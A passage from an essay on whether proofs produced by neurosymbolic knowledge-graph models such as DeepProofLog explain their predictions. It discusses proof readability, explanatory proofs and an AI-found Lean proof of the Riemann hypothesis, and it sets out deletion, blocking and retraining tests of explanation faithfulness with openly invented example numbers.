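| one rule with 25 body atoms | 26 | 2 | 25 |
| neighbour rule applied 24 times | 49 | 25 | 2 |

The chain is almost twice as long as the single step, but at each point the reader needs only the location of one country and the next border. In the single step, the reader must take in 25 conditions together. A rule with many body atoms is therefore likely to be harder to follow than a long proof made of small rules. However, the chain would hardly convince a geographer, so a proof can be easy to follow without being a good argument.

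Some steps are hard because of their logic. Many students in the 2020 study struggled with steps that combine "every" or "only" with "some". One reason is that "Anna has only children who are doctors" does not imply that she has a child who is a doctor. In formal logic, the sentence is true even if Anna has no children, which sounds wrong to most people.

Other steps are so trivial that they look like mistakes. The long version of the proof about cell cultures twice states that anything that is both an atom and a cell is an atom and a cell. Under the fixed set of inference rules, this step is needed to derive that such a thing is an atom. A human reader would not have noticed its absence and may wonder why it is there.

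The names used in a proof also affect how well people follow it, which makes experiments difficult. Some students found long technical terms hard to track, but familiar words make people more likely to judge the statements instead of following the argument. Borgwardt and colleagues used the statement "every vegetarian is a person" in a training example and found that people who thought of plant-eating animals as vegetarians stopped paying attention to the proof. The later studies avoided this with invented words, as in "Every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes", and some participants then reported being overloaded.

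By these standards, DeepProofLog's proofs have advantages. They use a single kind of step, their rules don't contain the word "only", and a reader of the Italy proof has to remember just two facts. The printed examples lose part of this advantage because they use numbers for entities, and the numbers mean no more to a reader than a made-up word like "woal". Replacing them with names would be an easy improvement, but it would also let readers accept a conclusion because they already believe it.

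### Shorter proofs and harder steps

If people prefer short proofs, a system could look for the shortest one. The simplest method is to shorten an existing proof. Borgwardt and colleagues made their short versions by dropping the trivial steps and merging certain pairs of steps.

A program can also search all possible proofs for the one that scores best on some measure. *Finding Good Proofs for Description Logic Entailments Using Recursive Quality Measures* (2021) studies measures that a program can compute from the last step of a proof and the scores of the smaller proofs that lead to it. Depth is one such measure, because a proof is one step deeper than the deepest of those smaller proofs. For a measure like this, the program can find the best proof of each premise separately and combine them.

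The number of different statements can't be minimized one part at a time, because two parts of a proof can share statements. Suppose a program can prove each of two premises with its own four-statement argument, or both with one shared five-statement argument. The separate argument is shorter for either premise alone, but proving both premises takes eight statements with separate arguments and only five with the shared one. Which proof is shorter also depends on how the system displays it. A tree repeats a shared statement every time the proof uses it, while a graph shows it once and draws several arrows from it.

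Shortening a proof usually makes the remaining steps harder. *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* reports interviews with ten people who often work with description logics. The 2022 study included "elimination" proofs, which tend to have fewer but more intricate steps, and proofs from a reasoning program called Elk, which uses small standard steps. Six of the ten found an elimination proof easier as a whole, but seven preferred the Elk proof when asked about single inference steps. Some participants thought people would get used to the more complex steps in time.

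A rough calculation shows when merging steps makes a proof easier to follow. Suppose a reader follows each step of a ten-step proof with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance of following the whole proof is 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. If the steps are merged in pairs and the reader follows each of the five merged steps with probability 0.93, the chance rises to 0.70, but at 0.88 it falls to 0.53. Merging helps if the probability for each merged step is above 0.95², or about 0.90. Real readers do not fail independently at each step, and no one has measured these probabilities for DeepProofLog's rules. Borgwardt and colleagues mention older experiments by Horridge and others on what makes a justification hard, and an older probabilistic model by Nguyen and others that estimates how understandable a proof of a few steps is.

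Merging steps also hides where an argument goes wrong. Merging every step of the proof about cell cultures leaves a single step from the five statements to the conclusion. Each statement may look reasonable on its own, and the reader no longer sees the intermediate claim that most people would object to, which is that a cell culture contains something that is both an atom and a cell.

Another drawback of choosing the shortest proof in a system like DeepProofLog is that that proof may contribute very little to the score.

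### Proofs that do not show why

Even a reader who follows every step of a proof may not learn why the conclusion holds, as mathematicians know from their own proofs. For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n², so 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. One proof uses induction. The first case holds because 1 = 1², and each case leads to the next because the next odd number is 2n + 1 and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². Another proof arranges n² dots in a square. Adding the next odd number of dots as an L-shaped border makes the square one row and one column larger. Many people feel that both proofs establish the result but only the dots show why it holds.

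Philosophers disagree about what the difference is. Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a characteristic property of something in the theorem, so that varying the property gives proofs of related theorems. The dot proof fits this criterion well. If we build up cubes instead of squares, the layers contain 1, 7, 19 and 37 blocks, and the running totals are cubes. But the induction adapts to cubes just as easily, so the criterion may not separate the two proofs.

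Marc Lange argued in 2009 that proofs by induction generally do not explain, because the same reasoning could start anywhere. For example, to prove that the first n odd numbers sum to n², we can start from 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 = 25 and add 11 to reach the next case or subtract 9 to reach the one before. If induction explained its results, the first case would help to explain the fifth and the fifth would help to explain the first. Rules that derive a father's surname from his son's and the son's from his father's have the same circularity. But a reader comfortable with algebra may immediately see n² + 2n + 1 as a square and its border, so whether a proof explains seems to depend partly on who reads it.

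The recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is an extreme case of a proof that establishes a result without giving a reason people can read. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independently written programs had accepted it. They also looked forward to work that would explain its new ideas.

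*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes further checks, which found no errors, and a much shorter version of the proof that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted on 25 November. It has about 76,000 lines, while an edition meant to be more readable has about 300,000, so here too the shortest proof is not the easiest to read. Rubinstein has also been writing a guide in ordinary mathematical language. The 265-page draft of 22 November reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements, but it proves none of them outright and still relies on the Lean code for them.

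De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, would not call such code a proof. They argue that a proof has to be something people can share, understand and gain insight from, though they admit that human proofs often have gaps and small mistakes. The Lean code avoids those flaws but doesn't offer that understanding. Whether or not we call it a proof, it establishes that the hypothesis is true. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, describes a view now common among mathematicians, that proofs were always a stand-in for understanding and lose their value in that role when machines can produce them without understanding. Sanderson proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations" as well as for proofs.

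A classifier's proof is short enough to read, but unlike the Lean code, it does not guarantee that its conclusion is true, because its rules have exceptions. If it also fails to show readers why the model decided as it did, there is much less reason to use it.

### Reading only the step in doubt

A defender of proofs can reply that nobody has to read a whole proof, just as engineers do not read every line of a program to fix one fault. *Evonne*, a tool for viewing description-logic proofs, supports this kind of partial reading. The 2022 version lets users hide the part of a proof that supports any given statement, click on a single step of an Elk proof to see the rule it applies, and specify which terms they already know.

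Logic supports this defence. If every step is valid and the conclusion is false, at least one premise of the last step must be false. The reader can find that premise, check the premises it was derived from, and repeat until they reach a false starting assumption. In a proof with 31 statements on five levels, where each step has two premises, this takes at most eight judgements. The Turkey and Europe example takes fewer. Turkey borders Greece and Greece is in Europe, so the neighbour rule must be false.

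The method works only if the reader already knows that the conclusion is false and can judge the statements along the way. It doesn't help when a true conclusion rests on a poor reason, such as a natural death inferred from a connection with Los Angeles, because the search must start from a false conclusion. It also can't resolve a doubt that isn't about a particular step. For example, a reader may agree with every line of both proofs and still ask why asia ranks above europe.

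The evidence that people benefit from opening a proof piece by piece is also weak so far. One format in Study III was an interactive tree that at first showed only the conclusion and let people reveal the statements behind it. People scored no better with it than with fixed diagrams or text, although the questions were so hard that a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. *Comprehending Structured Proofs*, by Fuller, Weber and colleagues, studied a related format from mathematics teaching that includes summaries of the argument. Some students valued the summaries, but many complained that the proofs "jumped around" and made them search for information in different places.

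Borgwardt and colleagues suggest that a good explanation is more like a dialogue, where the user can ask further questions. For a classifier, the most useful questions would often be about changed cases, such as what the system would answer if Germany did not border France, or if the query were about Austria. A system can answer these by running again, but the user then learns how the model behaves from the new answers rather than from the proof.

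Researchers could test how much the proof itself helps people predict the model. They would show one group the model's answer with its proof, a second group the answer with only the cited facts, and a third group the answer alone. Everyone would then predict the model's top answer after a fact had been changed. If the top answer stays the same in nine out of ten cases, people who always predict "no change" will be right 90 percent of the time without understanding the model, so researchers should choose cases in which the answer changes about half the time. If people who saw the proof did no better than people who saw only the cited facts, the logical steps would not have helped them predict the model.

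## How to test whether a prediction depends on its proof

To find out whether an answer depended on its proof, researchers have to change the system and run it again. Being able to predict a model's answers from its proofs reveals something about the model, but it doesn't show that the answers depend on the proofs. The table lists five such changes and one test with readers. The last column gives the result that would count against the claim that the proof determines or explains the decision.

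| Test | What to change | What to measure | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a fact | Remove a fact that every proof of the answer uses | The answer's score and rank | The answer keeps its rank |
| Delete a rule | Remove one rule from the program | Rank changes for queries whose proofs use the rule, and for all others | Both groups change about equally |
| Alter the embeddings | Keep the rules and facts but swap the vectors of two entities | The ranking | The top answer changes although its proof is still valid |
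| Remove the embedding prior | Run the model with the proofs only, then with the prior only | The top answer in each run | The prior alone gives the same answer |
| Replace the proof | Block the displayed proof, then block another valid one instead | The fall in the score each time | Blocking the displayed proof makes no more difference |
| Ask people | Change a fact and show readers the original proof | How often they predict the new answer | They do no better than readers who saw no proof |

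### Deleting a border and removing the prior

Suppose the five-clause program of Jiao and colleagues is used to choose between europe and asia for the query locatedIn(italy, ?). It proves europe with a success probability of 0.84 and cannot prove asia. The paper does not say how this probability is combined with RotatE's score, so suppose the final score is their average. Models A and B have the same proof and differ only in RotatE's scores. All the numbers are invented.

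| Version | A: europe | A: asia | B: europe | B: asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Border between Italy and France deleted | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Proofs only | 0.84 | 0 | 0.84 | 0 |
| RotatE only | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Deleting the border removes Italy's only proof, and the score for europe falls by 0.42 in both models. Europe still ranks first in Model A, so the proof raised the score but did not change the answer, whereas asia now ranks first in Model B, so that answer did depend on the proof. Measuring only the fall in the score would miss this difference.

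With the prior removed, both models rank europe first, so the proofs are enough for the right answer. This doesn't show that the complete model needed them. The last row shows that Model B did, because RotatE alone ranks asia first. In Model A, either the proofs or RotatE alone gives the right answer.

Developers could run both versions on a whole test set and count the correct answers that only the proofs can produce. On the Family dataset, RotatE alone is correct so often that such answers can make up at most 6 percent of those DeepProofLog gets right.

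Removing the prior from a trained model can also make the proofs look weaker than they are. The network learned an adjustment to RotatE's output, so it may have learned little about queries that RotatE already answered well. Retraining without the prior avoids this problem, but it measures what proofs could achieve alone rather than what they contributed to the original model. It would make sense to report both results.

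### When other proofs remain

Deleting a fact used in one proof can make that proof look irrelevant if the model can reach the same answer through another. For example, if each of Germany's nine borders supports a separate proof of an answer, testing whether the answer depends on proofs at all requires deleting all nine borders.

The softmax can also make a proof's contribution look smaller in a deletion test. In the earlier example, Turkey's score for asia was 0.78, of which the proof through Iraq contributed 0.57 and the proof through Iran 0.21. If we delete the border with Iraq but leave the vectors unchanged, the softmax divides the probability between Iran and Greece, and Iran's share rises from 0.24 to 0.73. The score falls only to 0.63, so the proof through Iraq seems to have contributed 0.15 rather than 0.57.

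Deleting the border with Greece raises the score for asia from 0.78 to about 0.86, even though no successful proof that Turkey lies in Asia uses this border. The score rises because the border had taken up 9 percent of the probability at the second step.

A developer can avoid both effects by blocking a proof instead of deleting a fact. The prover still selects Iraq as often as before, but the attempt counts as a failure, so the score falls by exactly 0.57, to 0.21. Blocking measures how much of the current score came through a proof. A user who wants to know what happens if a fact is false needs to delete the fact, which shows what the model would do with a different graph.

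Blocking can also test whether the system displays the right proof. Blocking the proof through Iran lowers Turkey's score by 0.21, much less than blocking the one through Iraq, so a system that can show only one should show Iraq. For Germany, blocking any one of the nine proofs lowers the score by about 0.10, so the proof through France explains the prediction no better than the one through Austria. Researchers could run the same comparison with readers by showing some of them the displayed proof and others a valid proof to which the model gives little weight. If both groups predict the model's outputs equally well, the choice of proof gave them no information about the model.

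### Changing the rules or the vectors

Deleting a rule tests many proofs at once. Suppose a developer removes the neighbour rule. If 30 percent of the queries whose proofs used it lose their correct top answer, compared with 2 percent of the others, the rule clearly matters. If the figures are 3 and 2 percent, most of the answers proved with that rule did not need it. The comparison is useful because a rule can appear in many explanations without guiding the model, as happened with PoLo.

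A developer could test the influence of the embeddings by swapping the vectors of italy and turkey while leaving every rule and fact in place. The prover would find the same proofs. If Italy's success probability for europe fell from 0.84 to about 0.09, the vectors rather than the proofs would account for the difference between the two countries. But a swap can produce combinations of vectors that were absent from the network's training, so a poor result might only reflect the unfamiliar input. Swapping similar countries, such as Italy and Spain, would give a baseline.

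A more drastic version gives all entities the same vector, so the network can no longer distinguish Iraq from Greece or Asia from Europe. Each of Turkey's three neighbours gets a third of the probability, and asia scores twice as high as europe because two of the three are in Asia. The model's remaining accuracy comes from the rules, the relations and the number of proofs. The lost accuracy depended on what the network had learned about particular entities, which the proofs don't show.

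### Deleting facts and retraining

The Italy table uses the same RotatE scores before and after the border is deleted from the graph, but RotatE learned its vectors from a graph that included this border. Retraining without it might lower RotatE's score for europe from 0.90 to 0.70. Europe would still win in Model A, by 0.35 to 0.15, but the answer to another query could easily change. A deletion test that leaves the prior unchanged therefore understates how much the answer depends on the deleted fact.

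Researchers who explain pure embedding models have to deal with this problem all the time, because deleting a fact has no effect on such a model until someone retrains it. The best-known method is Kelpie, which Rossi, Firmani and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Link Prediction Systems based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, introduced with two definitions. For a prediction about an entity such as Italy:

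- A **necessary explanation** is the smallest set of training facts about Italy whose removal, followed by retraining, changes the top answer.
- A **sufficient explanation** is the smallest set of facts about Italy that, when copied to other entities, makes the model give them the same answer.

For example, a border with France would be sufficient if adding neighbourOf(japan, france) to the graph made the model place Japan in Europe, and the same happened with other countries outside Europe. This would also be a good test for DeepProofLog, because the new fact gives Japan a valid proof of being in Europe. The result would show whether the network relies on the rule when Japan's vector is typical of a country in Asia.

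Testing every set of facts would require retraining the model far too many times, so Kelpie learns only a new vector for the entity and keeps the rest of the model fixed. To check its choices, Rossi and colleagues took 100 correct predictions for each model and graph, removed all the facts in their necessary explanations, retrained the whole model and counted how many answers were no longer ranked first. The table gives the results for the embedding model ComplEx. CRIAGE is an older method that estimates the effect of removing a single fact.

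| Explanation | FB15k-237 | WN18RR | YAGO3-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRIAGE, one fact | 9 | 18 | 5 |
| Kelpie, one fact | 44 | 70 | 87 |
| Kelpie, several facts allowed | 59 | 98 | 96 |

Removing several facts often changes a prediction when removing one does not, for the same reason as with Germany. One model correctly predicted that the town of Penarth is in Wales. Removing the fact that it lies in South Wales did not change the prediction, because the graph also placed it in Glamorgan and the Vale of Glamorgan. The model gave a different answer only after all three facts were removed. When Rossi and colleagues removed only random parts of the longer explanations, the effect shrank by 39 to 76 percent, so Kelpie was not just adding irrelevant facts.

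In *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2022 Paper*, Kondylakis repeated these experiments and got similar numbers. A later test, in *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues, 2025), was less favourable to Kelpie. It used 50 top-ranked predictions of a ComplEx model on FB15k-237. After the researchers removed Kelpie's explanations and retrained the model, 72 percent of the predictions still ranked first, compared with 41 percent in the original study. With CRIAGE's explanations, 96 percent did. Samples of 50 and 100 are small, but chance is unlikely to produce a gap of 31 points. The result probably depends a great deal on how the researchers trained the model and ran the test.

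Lonardi and colleagues also warn against relying on one summary number. Suppose two correct answers both rank second. One deletion method moves both to third, while another leaves one in second and moves the other to fourth. Both methods lower the answers by two places in total, but the MRR falls to 0.33 with the first and 0.38 with the second. Lonardi and colleagues recommend reporting the changes in rank together with the length of the explanations, because a method that deletes more facts has more chances to change the answer.

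A neural network trained twice on the same data can give different answers, so some predictions will change even without any deletions. If 6 of 100 top answers change after plain retraining and 20 change after deleting the cited facts and retraining, only about 14 of those 20 changes are evidence for the explanations. Another control is to delete the same number of random facts about the same entity.

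*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation* describes another distortion, which affects tests that remove the parts of an input an explanation ranks highest and then retrain the model.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) notes that accuracy can stay unexpectedly high if some of the removed parts had counted against the right answer, as Turkey's border with Greece does. It suggests a second test that removes the lowest-ranked parts first, so that the results can be compared. If an explanation is good, removing the parts it ranks highest should reduce accuracy more than removing those it ranks lowest.

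Fully retraining the model for every candidate explanation usually takes too much computation. *Hakken* (2026), a system for predicting discoveries, instead uses a simpler substitute model to estimate in seconds how adding or removing facts would change the scores. These estimates can narrow down the candidates, but developers still need to check them by retraining the real model for a sample of cases.

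All these results come from models that don't produce proofs. Jiao and colleagues report neither a deletion test nor a run without the prior. Kelpie would need some changes to work on DeepProofLog, because it tests only facts that mention the query's entity. It would test Italy's border with France but not the fact that France lies in Europe, which the proof also needs. It also removes at most four facts, which is too few to break all nine of Germany's proofs.

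### People and language models as judges

Rossi and colleagues also tested Kelpie's explanations on 44 people, most of them with no background in computer science. They asked what would happen if someone removed the facts in an explanation from the training data, or added them for other entities, and 84.9 percent of the answers were correct. The questions were easier than those in the studies of logical proofs, where scores were much lower. The options were the actual effect, "nothing would change", "I don't know" and a nonsensical answer. Since "nothing would change" was never correct, people who remembered the definition of a necessary explanation could choose the right option without understanding the model. A harder test would include deletions that leave the model's prediction unchanged.

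Because such studies are expensive, Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi (2025), in *LP-DIXIT*, replaced the people with a language model. The language model completes a query twice, once without the explanation and once with it. The explanation's score is

score = (1 if the answer with the explanation matches the model's, otherwise 0) − (1 if the answer without it matches, otherwise 0)

An explanation gets +1 if it helps the judge, −1 if it misleads the judge and 0 if it makes no difference. Any sensible explanation of why Italy is in Europe would get 0, because a language model can answer correctly without it.

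The score also doesn't show whether the model used the explanation. Suppose a model wrongly places Italy in Asia because of its vectors, and the system prints a proof based on Italy's trade with China. If the judge then answers "asia", the proof gets +1, although it played no part in the prediction. The judge is asked for the entity that makes the statement true, not the one that a particular model would choose. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026), a paper on knowledge graphs built by AI agents, makes the related objection that asking a judge whether evidence supports a fact doesn't test whether the system would still have produced that fact from the evidence left after a deletion.

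Barile and colleagues found that their judge agreed overall with human evaluations, and that explanations with a single fact worked best. Longer explanations score better on deletion tests. In *eXpath* (2024), for instance, Kelpie's average score on one deletion measure rose from 0.495 with one fact to 0.691 with four. These findings are compatible because a reader needs only South Wales to guess that Penarth is in Wales, but a deletion test has to remove every fact that would support the same answer. The best explanation for a reader may therefore leave out facts that the prediction depends on.

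*GRainsaCK* (Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi, 2025) is a software library that makes these comparisons easier to repeat. With one command, it trains an embedding model, selects predictions, generates explanations with Kelpie, CRIAGE or other methods, and scores them with LP-DIXIT. It also offers random facts as baseline explanations. It checks the judge on datasets with known explanations, including one about French royal families for which people rated how intuitive each explanation was. Agreement with such ratings is evidence that the judge can identify plausible explanations, but not that it can identify faithful ones.

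The library paper leaves benchmark results for a later release and says that comparing interpretable prediction methods is beyond its purpose. In the October 2025 talk *Link Prediction and Explanations on Knowledge Graphs*, d'Amato (2025) still listed a user study to compare with LP-DIXIT as a next step and called for a standard protocol covering several aspects of an explanation. For proof-producing models, such a protocol should include at least one test that changes the model's input, because a judge who only reads the proof cannot detect a prior that determines the answer.

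### Correcting and auditing a system through its proofs

Even if a proof doesn't fully explain a decision, it gives users something specific to dispute. Suppose the graph wrongly states that Italy borders Iraq, and the system proves from this that Italy lies in Asia. A user who reads the proof can point to the false statement. Deleting it removes every derivation that uses it, without retraining, and a program can confirm that none remain.

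The effect on the final score is less certain. RotatE may have learned from the false border and keep giving asia a high score until someone retrains it. Unless the system multiplies RotatE's score by the success probability, it could still predict asia without a proof. Training on the false fact may also have changed DeepProofLog's own vectors, which could affect the weights of the remaining proofs.

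A record of which evidence supports a fact can also be wrong, so it needs testing before anyone relies on it for corrections. *Keep Your Receipts* treats each record as a prediction of what would happen without that evidence, then deletes the evidence and reruns the system. In DeepProofLog, the logical part of such a prediction is certain to be right, because a derivation fails without its facts, but the part about the ranking still needs testing.

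Similarly, before withdrawing a bad rule such as the neighbour rule, a developer could list every known derivation that uses it and every query that would be left without a proof. Withdrawing this rule would remove the proof that Turkey is in Europe, but also the proof that Italy is. Knowing this in advance is an advantage over retraining a neural network and hoping that the error disappears. With a prior, the list of lost proofs remains accurate, but the answers may not change, since RotatE can learn regularities that resemble the withdrawn rule.

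Explanations can also reveal regularities that nobody would have chosen as rules. Rossi and colleagues examined why embedding models correctly predicted people's birthplaces in YAGO3-10, and repeatedly found that the explanation was a football team. The models placed Nikola Jerkan's birth in Split because he was affiliated with the Croatian national team. Adding the same team facts to other people's entries changed their predicted birthplaces too, which confirmed that the models relied on them. Researchers could then correct the imbalance in the data. In a proof-based system, a rule linking teams to birthplaces would be visible in the program, but a similar association in the prior would not appear in any proof.

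An audit of the rules should therefore record how many proofs use each rule, what share of the success probability passes through those proofs, and how many top answers change when the rule is removed. The first two figures describe the proofs and are accurate regardless of the prior. Only the third shows whether the rule affects decisions, and it could be zero even for a rule that appears in thousands of proofs. DeepProofLog's program for Family has 48 rules, so measuring the third figure for every rule would take 48 additional runs of the trained model.
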